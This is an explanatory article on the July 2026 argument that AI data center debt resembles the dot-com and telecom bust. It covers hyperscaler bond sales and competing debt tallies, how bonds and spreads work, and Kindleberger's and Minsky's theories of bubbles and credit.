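# Dot-com bubble comparisons in the July 2026 debate over AI data center debt

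## The July 2026 argument and the borrowing behind it

The dot-com bubble was a steep rise in the share prices of internet and technology companies in the late 1990s. It ended in the dot-com crash, which ran from March 2000 to October 2002. The telecom bust overlapped the crash. Starting in 2001, a wave of companies that had borrowed heavily to build telephone and internet networks defaulted and went bankrupt. In July 2026 commentators compared the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) to this period because of debt. The largest technology companies had long paid for their buildings and machines with their own cash, but they were now selling bonds on a record scale to build data centers, the warehouses full of computers on which AI models run.

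Reuben Gregg Brewer, a writer for the investment publisher The Motley Fool, made the comparison on 11 July in an article that the stock exchange operator Nasdaq republished. His version is useful to examine because it is short and its claims can be checked separately, but it is hard to understand without knowing about the borrowing that prompted it.

### Who was borrowing, and why

The five companies that build the largest data centers, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Microsoft and Oracle. The debate also often includes Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and SpaceX, the rocket company that moved into AI by acquiring the developer xAI. Neither is a hyperscaler, which explains much of the disagreement over how much "the hyperscalers" have borrowed.

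Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that four of the five hyperscalers have been profitable for a long time, with Oracle the exception. This raises the question of why they are borrowing.

A software business is cheap to expand because each extra copy of a program costs next to nothing. Little of the revenue has to go into capital spending, which is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Cloud computing, which rents out computing power over the internet, already required server farms, and AI data centers then pushed the cost up much faster, as PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure* recounts. In April 2026 Meta raised both ends of its planned capital spending range for the year by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It blamed more expensive memory chips and extra data center capacity,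 and admitted that it had consistently underestimated its need for computing power. S&P Global predicted that capital spending by all five companies together would reach about $750 billion in 2026, or 38 percent of their revenue, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson, in remarks reported by Techstrong IT, blamed the companies' weak cash flow on how suddenly and how much their business had changed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the change by saying demand for AI computing kept exceeding supply. Jason Pompeii of the rating agency Fitch was more skeptical, calling it "demand hype that is very aspirational at this point".

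Whether a company can pay for all this itself depends on its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow (the cash its business brings in before capital spending) minus capital spending. In July, Goldman Sachs projected operating cash flow of roughly $778 billion for the five in 2026, against capital spending of about $750 billion, as Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters. That leaves about $28 billion, less than four cents of every dollar of operating cash flow, to cover dividends and repay old debts.

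The combined figure also makes the weaker companies look stronger than they are, since Microsoft's spare cash does not pay for Amazon's chips. Amazon's free cash flow was already negative in the quarter that ended in March. Alphabet then reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2004, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). In the quarter to September, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, and Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026). Goldman's small surplus now looks optimistic. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six companies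 it classes as hyperscalers, and no recovery until 2029.

### How a bond works

If a company's business brings in $100 million in cash in a year and it spends $130 million on servers, its free cash flow is minus $30 million. It could cover the shortfall by drawing down savings, selling new shares or selling bonds.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. If the company sells $30 million of 30-year bonds at 5 percent, it pays the holders $1.5 million in interest every year and returns the $30 million after 30 years. A holder who wants the money sooner can sell the bond to another investor at the market price. If similar new bonds start to pay 5.2 percent, buyers won't pay full price for one that pays 5 percent, and each $1,000 of the old bond drops to about $970. The yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls.

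Lenders compare every company with the government. The spread is the difference in yield between a company's bond and a government bond of the same length. If the company's bond yields 5 percent and the government's yields 4, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. IESE Insight reports that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on 30 October 2025, and that the 30-year portion paid 98 basis points over United States Treasury bonds. Meta therefore pays $9.8 million a year more than the government would on each $1 billion of that portion. The spread measures what lenders charge for the particular borrower. A company's borrowing can become more expensive because government yields have risen, even if its spread hasn't changed, and Axios noted that this was also happening in July 2026.

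The cover ratio is the value of the orders investors place before a sale closes, divided by the amount sold. Meta's October sale drew orders of $125 billion, a cover ratio of about 4.2. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July 2026 drew orders of about $40 billion, a ratio of 1.6. This was one of several signs that demand was falling.

Rating agencies grade the chance that a borrower will fail to pay. A rating of BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Many funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade debt. Most of the hyperscalers are well above that threshold, with ratings between A and AA, but Standard and Poor's (S&P) cut Oracle to BBB- on 9 July.

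Leverage is how much of a company or an asset its owners have paid for with debt. It can be measured against earnings, assets or equity (the owners' own money), and the results differ widely. If a company owes $30 million and earns $60 million a year, its leverage is 0.5 times earnings. If it used that $30 million and $10 million of its own to buy a $40 million building, its leverage on the building is 75 percent of assets, or three times equity. Morgan Stanley's figure for the hyperscalers as a group rose from 0.9 times in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 times two quarters later, according to the Chinese journalist 董 in *AI“无底洞”！亚马逊再发债250亿美元，AI概念债券遭全线抛售*. That put them above the whole energy sector.

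Public bonds are only one way to raise the money, and some of the others leave less of a trace:

- The company can sign a lease at $10 million a year for 15 years on a data center that is still under construction. It has promised $150 million. Until the lease begins, that is an off-balance-sheet obligation: a binding commitment which the company discloses in the notes to its accounts but does not count as debt.
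- It can borrow its $30 million directly from an investment fund. This is private credit, and it involves neither a bank nor a public bond.
- It can rent its AI chips from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that usually borrows heavily to buy them. If the neocloud owes $80 million on $100 million of chips, the debt exists, but on someone else's books.
- A chipmaker can lend the company $10 million to buy $10 million of chips. That is vendor financing, a term that also covers a supplier's investments in its customers.
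- The chipmaker can instead pay $10 million for a stake in the company, which commits in return to buy $10 million of chips. The money goes out as an investment and comes back as revenue, hence the name circular financing.

### Bloomberg's $350 billion

According to figures Bloomberg compiled and published on Friday 10 July, the five hyperscalers had added about $350 billion of debt over five years, roughly doubling what they owed.

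Other outlets soon misreported this. The subheading of The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn* describes the companies as doubling their debt "to $350bn", but $350 billion was the increase, which puts the doubled total near $700 billion. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted even more, $1.35 trillion on the books of the five American technology giants, a figure cited by the Fortune journalist Ma (2026) in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*. Nikkei presumably included liabilities that Bloomberg left out, such as leases already under way.

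Techstrong IT's account is also inconsistent about the period. It says the five companies added the $350 billion "since 2019", one sentence after saying that their debt doubled in five years, which in July 2026 is a different period. The 2019 date probably comes from a second Bloomberg figure, for interest. Business Report's *Tech giants are piling on debt to fund AI expansion* and a fuller Chinese account, 新浪网's *AI投资狂潮之下 科技巨头债务规模翻倍* (2026), both give five years for the debt, which is the correct period. They use 2019 only as the starting point for interest payments, which had more than doubled since then to over $10 billion a year.

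Most of the increase seems to have come in a recent jump after four or five quiet years, rather than the steady climb that "doubled over five years" suggests. The five companies sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, then $121 billion in 2025, according to a Bank of America count that Tracy reported for Reuters. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) gives a Bloomberg calculation of more than $300 billion since the start of 2025 for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle alone.

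The same timing makes the $10 billion interest bill less reassuring, because it covers 2025 and excludes interest on bonds sold in 2026. The bill is small compared with the free cash flow of Alphabet alone, which 新浪网 puts at $64 billion as of the end of March. At an assumed 5 percent, however, $194 billion of new bonds would cost another $9.7 billion a year, nearly doubling the bill.

### How much they sold in 2026

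The $194 billion figure is the most careful of the mid-year counts. Murugaboopathy took it from London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) data. It covers bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold up to 7 July, compared with roughly $108 billion in all of 2025. S&P counted $225 billion.

The two figures differ because they cover different borrowers and dates. S&P's stops at midyear and includes what it called "related entities", among them Nvidia. Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Adding both sales to LSEG's figure gives $244 billion, which matches the worldwide total for those six companies to 9 July in TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026). Subtracting the $25 billion of bonds that Amazon sold in the second week of July leaves $219 billion, close to S&P's number. If S&P's related entities include SpaceX, the two counts cover nearly the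 same bonds.

The total also depends on which currencies are counted. *AI融资狂潮降温？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives only $182 billion for the same six companies because it counts only investment-grade dollar bonds. The remaining $62 billion or so would then be mostly in other currencies. According to The Next Web, the hyperscalers sold no bonds outside the dollar in 2024, but Alphabet has since borrowed in yen, sterling, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars within a single year.

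Other totals are larger because they include more than bonds. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a data service, adds the new shares that the five companies sold. Goldman Sachs includes loans and any borrower connected to AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) gives a count by the data firm Dealogic that is at the low end because it stops earlier.

| Count, and where it appeared | Borrowers | What it includes | Period in 2026 | Total |
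|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealogic, in 24/7 Wall St. | The five hyperscalers | Bonds | January to May | $159 billion |
| 金融界 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX | Investment-grade bonds in dollars | To about 8 July | $182 billion |
| LSEG, in Murugaboopathy | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Bonds | To 7 July | $194 billion |
| S&P, in Ma | Hyperscalers and related entities such as Nvidia | Bonds | To midyear | $225 billion |
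| TrendForce | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX | Bonds worldwide | To 9 July | $244 billion |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, in Axios | The five hyperscalers | Bonds and new shares | To 22 July | $302 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, in Axios | All AI-related borrowers | Bonds and loans | To late July | $489 billion |

These figures all measure debt issued, which can exceed the debt added. A company that sells $25 billion of bonds and uses $5 billion of the proceeds to repay old ones adds only $20 billion of debt. Amazon listed debt repayment among the possible uses of the money it raised in July, along with acquisitions and capital spending.

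S&P's $225 billion was a rise of 974 percent, but from a low base. It implies that the same companies had sold only about $21 billion of debt by the middle of 2025, before that year's big sales in the autumn: $18 billion from Oracle in September, $30 billion from Meta in October and $25 billion from Alphabet in November. LSEG found that debt sales in little more than half of 2026 were 79 percent higher than in the whole of 2025, which is a better guide and still a very large rise. Earlier in 2026 Bank of America had raised its forecast of the five companies' new debt for the full year from $140 billion to $175 billion. Four of them had together passed that by 7 July.

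Borrowing continued at this pace into the autumn. Moltzen reported that a Federal Reserve measure of debt for the AI buildout had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports both that figure and a separate estimate of $599 billion. The Federal Reserve's measure includes public sales and those open only to large institutions, but not securities that a company places privately with a few investors.

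### Brewer's argument

Brewer's article closed an awkward week for the lenders. Amazon opened its $25 billion sale on Tuesday 7 July, S&P downgraded Oracle on Thursday, Bloomberg published its figures on Friday, and the article appeared on Saturday. Its argument comes to five premises:

1. Bubbles pass through five stages: displacement (something new changes what investors expect), boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic.
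2. AI is late in the euphoria stage, with bouts of profit-taking.
3. A bubble does not need debt, but debt exaggerates it.
4. The dot-com crash shows what happens when a debt-fuelled bubble bursts.
5. Companies are increasingly paying for AI data centers with debt.

Brewer concludes from these that the bust could be harsh. He gives no date for it, and he hopes the bubble will deflate slowly instead of bursting. His publisher sells stock picks and recommends three of the companies he names.

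Premises 1 and 2 concern whether a bust is coming, and premises 3 to 5 concern how bad it would be. These are separate arguments, and either can fail without the other. Someone who thinks the five stages are worthless as a forecast can still accept that debt would make a collapse in AI spending worse. Someone else may agree that AI shares are in a bubble but doubt that debt would do much harm to companies this profitable. Premise 4 illustrates premise 3. If debt turned out to have contributed little to the dot-com crash, Brewer would lose his example, but the general claim has other support, including a model from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

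As evidence, Brewer points to bond sales of $25 billion each by Meta, SpaceX, Amazon and Nvidia, to Meta's plan to lease out spare computing capacity, and to Nvidia's deals with its own customers.

The bond sales are good evidence that technology companies' borrowing has changed. By 金融界's count, Amazon's July sale was the seventh of $25 billion or more by a technology company in 2026, and there were fewer than seven in the previous six years combined. The size of each sale is not necessarily a sign of distress. Dan Mead, who runs investment-grade bond sales at Bank of America, said that a company with large needs saves money and avoids market risk by borrowing in bulk once or twice a year. Two of Brewer's four borrowers, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not hyperscalers. Nvidia sells the chips and had not issued a bond for five years. SpaceX sold its bonds days after raising $86 billion in its initial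 public offering, so it had plenty of other money.

Premise 5 holds up without those two. Goldman expected the hyperscalers' debt issuance to equal about a third of their capital spending in 2026 and about 35 percent in 2027. The premise should keep the word "increasingly", because a third is far more than these companies used to borrow, but their operating cash flow is still by far the larger source of money. The network builders of the 1990s are a fair comparison only to the extent that they, too, had large profits from other business to fall back on.

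Goldman Sachs leaned toward Brewer's view that summer. Days before his article, it advised clients to hedge against a bubble in hyperscaler debt, 董 reported, though its warning was about bonds, not a repeat of 2000. On the other side, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told shareholders in April that AI was not a bubble. Luria, speaking of the debt alone, thought it would look bad only if the companies were borrowing ten times as much.

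## What a bubble is and where the five stages come from

Testing Brewer's first premise, that bubbles pass through five stages, requires a definition of a bubble that doesn't depend on the stages. Richard Thaler, a behavioral economist at the University of Chicago, gave the usual definition in a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review. He said that in a bubble, prices exceed a rational valuation of whatever people are trading. For a share or a building, that valuation is based on the income it will bring its owner.

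### Why nobody can see the gap

Money that arrives later is worth less today. If investors require a return of 8 percent a year, $5 due in a year is worth $4.63 now, because $4.63 invested at 8 percent grows to $5. Suppose a share will pay its owner $5 next year, and that the payment will grow by 3 percent a year forever after. The discounted payments add up to a simple formula:

value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

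Here that is $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $100. If the share trades at $150, future income justifies only two-thirds of the price.

But if the payment grows by 5 percent a year instead of 3, the share is worth $167 and $150 is cheap. Leaving growth at 3 percent and lowering the required return to 6 percent has the same effect. Anyone can look up the price, but the growth rate lies in the future and nobody can observe the return investors require. An economist who calls the share overpriced is therefore also assuming values for growth and the required return. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

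A later fall in the price doesn't settle the question. If growth disappoints and the share drops to $100, the people who paid $150 may still have made a sensible bet given what they knew. "In hindsight, every price is wrong," said Thaler's opponent in the debate, Eugene Fama, who developed the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information. Thaler showed a graph of American house prices, which stayed near 20 times annual rents for a long time, climbed from about 2000 and fell back after the financial crisis. Fama replied that prices later returned to their peak, so it is hard to say whether the rise or the fall was the mistake.

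The gap between price and value is visible in a few odd cases. A closed-end fund is a pool of investments whose shares trade on an exchange, so anyone can compare the share price with the value of the fund's holdings. One such fund had the ticker symbol CUBA, although it owned nothing in Cuba. For years it sold for 10 to 15 percent less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, its price jumped to 70 percent above the value of its holdings, although that value hadn't changed. Thaler admitted that anecdotes like this are the only clean tests, and Fama called them curiosities. AI shares can't be checked this way, since much of their value depends on profits that are years away.

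### Three booms that go by one name

The term "AI bubble" can refer to three things. In a share-price bubble, investors pay more for shares than future income justifies. In an investment boom that goes too far, companies build more capacity than customers will pay to use. In a credit boom, lenders lend more than borrowers can repay. Shareholders bear the loss in the first case, the owners of the unused capacity in the second, and the lenders in the third.

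Any of these can happen without the others. The CUBA fund's price soared although nobody was building anything. A company can use its own cash to build data centers it doesn't need while its shares trade at a reasonable price. Lending to developing countries in the 1970s was a credit boom in which share prices hardly mattered. The external debt of Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and others rose from $125 billion in 1972 to $800 billion in 1982, according to Kindleberger's *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis*, a chapter of the book that the five stages come from. The borrowers used new loans to pay the interest on old ones until the lenders stopped lending.

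More often the three reinforce one another. High share prices make it easy to raise money, and companies spend the money on construction, which brings in revenue for suppliers, whose shares then rise.

Share prices can still drop sharply while chip sales are booming. In November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, although Nvidia had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interpreted the fall as investors' judgment of how companies were financing AI, not of the technology. That is plausible, because government bond yields were near 5 percent and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates, but Nvidia was also going through a leadership crisis that week.

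Brewer moves between all three. His stages are about the mood of people buying shares, his bond figures are about credit, and the bonds pay for data centers that may or may not prove useful.

### From Minsky to the popular list

The five stages come from economic historian Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978). The book became the standard history of financial crises, and an eighth edition appeared in 2023 (Walker, 2023, *Q and A with Robert McCauley on Manias, Panics, and Crashes*). Kindleberger credited his model to Hyman Minsky, an American economist who believed that finance is unstable by nature, and popular versions of the list are often named after him.

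Mehrling (2023), in *Minsky and Kindleberger*, compared the texts and found that Minsky deserves only part of the credit for the five stages. Kindleberger worked from a single early paper that Minsky published in 1972. In that paper, a "displacement" is a shock that brings down a financial system already weakened by a long expansion. Kindleberger moved it to the beginning, as the outside event that sets off the boom. He kept citing Minsky for this, once referring readers to an essay that doesn't contain the word. Minsky dropped outside shocks altogether in his later work.

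Kindleberger's sequence is also longer than the popular one:

| Popular list | Kindleberger's version | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Displacement | A war, a harvest, a new policy or an invention such as the railroad opens up profits in at least one important sector. |
| Boom | Boom, fed by credit | Firms and households borrow to chase those profits. Demand outruns capacity, so prices and profits rise and attract more investment. |
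| Euphoria | Euphoria, then overtrading | People start buying in order to resell at a higher price. They overestimate profits, or buy with little money down. |
| Profit-taking | Insiders sell, then financial distress | Sales by insiders offset purchases by newcomers and prices level off. Investors begin to fear a rush for cash. |
| Panic | Revulsion, discredit, panic | A bankruptcy, a fraud or a fall in prices starts the rush. Banks stop lending against the asset, and prices fall further. |

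The panic ends when prices fall low enough that buyers return, when exchanges limit or halt trading, or when a central bank convinces people that cash will be available.

The most important thing the popular list leaves out is distress, an uneasy period when borrowers may not be able to pay but no crisis has begun. It can last for years. Kindleberger thought bank lending to developing countries was in distress by 1978, four years before Mexico's debt crisis made it obvious.

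Profit-taking, by contrast, is a poor marker of a stage. Kindleberger's chapter, in the edition that the economist Robert Aliber revised after Kindleberger's death, points out that every buyer needs a seller. Insiders are therefore selling to newcomers throughout the boom. The market value of Nasdaq shares grew by 41 percent in 1998 and then at an annual rate of 101 percent over the next fifteen months. The many people who took profits in 1998 missed the steepest part of the rise.

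### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky's own theory concerns how borrowers expect to repay. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky 1992) sorts them into three groups by comparing the cash their business brings in with the payments they owe. For example, three companies might each owe $100 million at 6 percent interest. Each must pay $6 million in interest this year and repay $10 million of the loan, a total of $16 million.

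- The hedge borrower brings in $20 million. It pays everything it owes and has $4 million left. ("Hedge" here has nothing to do with hedge funds.)
- The speculative borrower brings in $9 million. That covers the interest and $3 million of the repayment, so it has to borrow the other $7 million. It is safe as long as someone will lend.
- The Ponzi borrower brings in $4 million, which doesn't even cover the interest. It borrows $12 million to pay the rest, and its debt grows to $102 million. Its only alternative is to sell assets.

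Ponzi finance is named after Carlos Ponzi, who promised depositors in 1920s Boston 30 percent a month and could pay only while new deposits kept coming in. Minsky's Ponzi borrower need not be a fraud. For example, a developer with a half-finished building has no rent to pay interest with, but may be honest about that.

Negative free cash flow doesn't put a company in this group either, because Minsky's test leaves out capital spending, some of which a company could still cancel. The hyperscalers with negative free cash flow in 2026 needed outside money or savings to keep building at that pace, but not necessarily to pay interest.

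Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy from mostly hedge finance toward the other two kinds. Mehrling explains how this happens without assuming that anyone is irrational. Short loans are easier to get than long ones, so companies use them to buy long-lived equipment and count on renewing them. Each smooth renewal encourages borrower and lender to accept a thinner margin of safety. The boom also seems to prove them right, because one company's investment is another company's revenue. In the simplest version of Minsky's model, total profits equal total investment, so companies can repay their debts only while investment continues.

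A rise in interest rates can start the reversal. After this year's payments, the speculative borrower above owes $97 million. If the rate on all of that debt rises to 10 percent, the annual interest is $9.7 million, more than the company's $9 million income. The company is now a Ponzi borrower, although its business is as good as before. Companies in that position have to sell assets. When many sell at once, prices collapse, and so does the value of other borrowers' collateral.

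Aliber's revision changed this account so that companies slide from hedge to speculative to Ponzi finance when the economy slows. Mehrling objects that for Minsky the quality of debt gets worse during the boom, while everyone is still being paid, so on Minsky's view strong revenue is no evidence that borrowing is sound.

### Whether the boom needs credit

Brewer's third premise treats debt as optional, but credit plays a much larger part in the texts behind his five stages. Kindleberger wrote that an expansion of bank credit feeds the boom, and that the model "rests squarely" on the instability of that credit. He added that if banks were restrained, people would find other ways to pay, such as new kinds of loan or personal credit. Aliber's edition mentions vendor financing, which fueled booms before there were banks. Minsky called his hypothesis a theory of the impact of debt.

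Brewer is still right that bubbles don't need debt. Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* defines a bubble as "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes", with no mention of borrowing. But Kindleberger's explanation of how a bubble grows into a mania and then a financial crisis depends on credit. Without credit, most of what drives the last stages is missing, because there are no loans to call in and no lenders to refuse collateral. Shareholders can still panic, but their losses are less likely to force anyone else to sell. Brewer therefore can't assume that a bubble with little debt will go through those last stages.

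Kindleberger focused mainly on people who borrow to buy an asset and resell it at a higher price, while Minsky focused mainly on companies that borrow to invest. Minsky also counted every kind of financial middleman as a banker. Brewer took his stages from Kindleberger's theory, but the debt he worries about fits Minsky's better, because a hyperscaler that sells bonds to build a data center is borrowing to invest.

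### Whether anyone can date the stages at the time

Kindleberger's definition of a bubble requires that the price has already imploded. Aliber's edition adds a duration of fifteen to forty months but keeps the implosion. By this standard, people can identify a bubble only after it has burst, and "late euphoria" has a definite meaning only after the panic. Kindleberger also set no numerical thresholds for the earlier stages, such as how fast credit must grow in a boom or how many people must be buying to resell before a boom counts as euphoria.

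He wrote that not every upswing leads to mania and panic, and that moderate excesses die out on their own without damage. He described the book as a work of history, not forecasting. He also recalled that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the Dow Jones share index was at 6,400. The index later passed 11,000.

The larger problem is how Kindleberger chose his cases. He set out to study financial crises, so nearly every boom in his book ends in one. Readers therefore can't use the book to estimate how often booms end in panic. That would require a sample of booms chosen regardless of how they ended, including those that historians have forgotten because nothing went wrong.

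### Fama's objection and an attempt to answer it

Fama's Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Predictability is important because if shares that have soared do no worse afterward than other shares, on average, they can be called a bubble only in hindsight. In the debate with Thaler, Fama asked for a systematic way to identify bubbles before they end, and said that every statistical attempt had failed.

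Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) took up the challenge in *Bubbles for Fama* by searching the returns on 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups. An industry qualified if its shares returned at least 100 percent in two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points in that time, and returned at least 50 percent over five years. The last condition excluded industries that were merely recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more from any point within the next two years. They then repeated the exercise with industry sectors in other countries, using data from 1985 on.

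They found 40 American run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Abroad, 53 of 107 crashed. The odds depended heavily on how far prices had risen:

| Two-year return, both in total and above the market | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
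| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. In the two years after a 100 percent run-up, the American industries returned about zero on average, the same as the market. Some of them kept rising. The 21 that crashed usually rose further first, peaking five or six months after the run-up had qualified, with prices up another 30 percent. An investor who correctly spotted a bubble could easily have gone broke betting against it. German technology shares, for example, qualified in March 1998 and didn't peak until February 2000.

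The 19 American industries that didn't crash gained an average of 46 percent over the following two years. Health company shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years, with no serious fall until 1981. Airline shares rose sharply before 1980, then fell slightly over two years. In an Indian technology boom of the late 1990s, prices rose another 436 percent after the run-up had qualified for the sample. Histories of manias seldom include booms like these, which made up about half of the sample.

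Four of the run-ups were parts of the dot-com bubble and several more belonged to the boom of the late 1920s, so the 40 cases are weaker evidence than 40 independent ones would be. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this, however, and the foreign results were similar. They also acknowledged that a high chance of a crash doesn't prove that investors were irrational. People may pay a high price for shares in a promising new industry even though they know bad news would bring the price down, as in the example of the $150 share. The study does show that a very steep rise is itself a warning, available at the time and more useful than a judgment about which stage the market has reached.

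Run-ups were also more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when newer companies had risen more than older ones and when companies were issuing a lot of new shares. Heavy trading didn't help predict a crash, because it was common whether or not one followed. Sales growth didn't help either, at least in the United States, so fast-growing revenue didn't make a crash less likely. None of the characteristics measured borrowing by the companies or their shareholders. The study therefore gives Brewer some support for expecting a crash after a steep enough rise, but none for his claim that debt would make it worse.

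## Which stage the AI boom had reached

In July 2026 Brewer placed the AI boom late in the euphoria stage, with bouts of profit-taking. Such judgments are hard to make at the time. The dot-com bubble's peak is clear in hindsight, but investors struggled to identify it as it happened, even though Kindleberger's book was already available.

### The stages in the dot-com years

Histories of the bubble usually begin with Netscape, whose browser gave many people their first look at the web. The company was sixteen months old when it went public on 9 August 1995. It sold shares at $28 each, and they closed that day at $58.25. The index levels below are for the Nasdaq Composite, which covers all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

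| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite | Stage, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 1995 | Netscape's share sale | about 1,000 | Displacement |
| 5 December 1996 | Greenspan speaks of "irrational exuberance" | about 1,300 | Boom |
| 8 October 1998 | Low point after Russia's default | 1,419 | Boom |
| 31 December 1999 | End of a year in which the index rose 86 percent | 4,069 | Euphoria |
| 10 March 2000 | Peak | 5,049 | End of euphoria |
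| 23 May 2000 | End of the first plunge | 3,165 | Profit-taking or panic |
| 17 July 2000 | Top of a rally | 4,275 | Unclear |
| 9 October 2002 | Bottom, 78 percent below the peak | 1,114 | End of panic |

Greenspan gave his warning when the index was at about a quarter of its eventual peak. The warning was defensible as a judgment of value, since the index was lower in October 2002 than on the day he spoke. But it didn't help investors predict when the index would peak.

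The list would have been even more confusing to use in the autumn of 1998, when events looked like a panic but the index went on to more than triple in the next seventeen months. The index had fallen 30 percent between July and October, Russia had defaulted, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had persuaded a group of banks to rescue a large hedge fund.

In 2000, investors could have mistaken a temporary rebound for the end of the panic. The Nasdaq fell 37 percent in ten weeks, including 25 percent in a single week in April, and then rose 35 percent by mid-July. Anyone who bought the index at that point had lost about three-quarters of their money by October 2002. Shares in profitable companies also fell sharply. Cisco, which sold network equipment, was making large profits at the peak, but its share price fell 76 percent between January 2000 and the end of 2002, according to Thoelcke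 (2026) in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*.

### A sign for each stage of the AI boom

The displacement stage is the easiest to date. The investment firm Capital Group traces the latest round of investor enthusiasm to OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

The rise in share prices in 2025 is evidence of the boom stage. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 16 percent that year, and Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom and Microsoft contributed the most, according to *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026). By January 2026 those four companies plus Amazon and Meta made up almost 30 percent of the index, Carrier Management (2026) reported. The hyperscalers' bond sales also jumped, so credit was growing, as Kindleberger's version requires.

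Euphoria is harder to observe, because Kindleberger defined it by people's motive for buying. The best visible sign is probably SpaceX's initial public offering in June 2026. The company was briefly worth more than Microsoft. The Nasdaq Composite had climbed to a record above 27,000 at the start of that month, according to UnHerd (2026).

The rise was still much slower than in 1999. The index had gained about 60 percent in two years, from about 17,000, whereas it nearly tripled in the two years to March 2000. Greenwood and colleagues found that the probability of a crash reached about 50 percent only after a 100 percent rise. But their threshold applies to single industries measured against the market, so chip shares may have reached it even though the whole index did not.

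In November 2025 another Motley Fool article had used the same five stages and put AI in the boom. The market may have moved to a later stage by the time Brewer put it in "late euphoria" eight months later, since the Nasdaq rose a further 16 percent between the end of 2025 and early June, and SpaceX's offering came after that. But the list has no thresholds, so the two articles could also be describing much the same market, with Brewer more nervous about it.

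Profit-taking would show up as falling prices for the shares that had risen most. A panic would also involve a rush for cash and lenders refusing to lend.

### Share prices in July

Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported in Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026) that in early July Bloomberg's index of the "Magnificent Seven" technology stocks was 12.2 percent below its 29 May peak. The index tracks Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla.

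Chip shares then fell harder. Ma reported that Apple overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company on 17 July, after the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model that cost less to use than the leading American ones. SpaceX shares had dropped below their $135 offer price and were 45 percent below their high.

These falls are evidence that enthusiasm had cooled, but "profit-taking" is a guess about why people sold. Investors who sold Nvidia because a cheaper competitor had appeared were lowering their estimate of its future income rather than cashing in a gain. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares in the offering and sold them in mid-July took a loss.

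### What lenders charged

The bond market provided clearer evidence, because the amount investors offer to lend and the yield they demand are both observable. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that the cover ratio for hyperscaler bond sales, which is investors' orders divided by the amount of bonds for sale, fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. The ratio for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point, so lenders had become choosier about these companies in particular.

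Amazon's $25 billion sale on 7 July is the best-documented case, but published cover ratios differ. Murugaboopathy gives about 1.6, from research reports compiled by the data company AlphaSense. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*, gives 2.5 in an account that draws on Bank of America. The first ratio implies about $40 billion of orders, and the second implies $62.5 billion.

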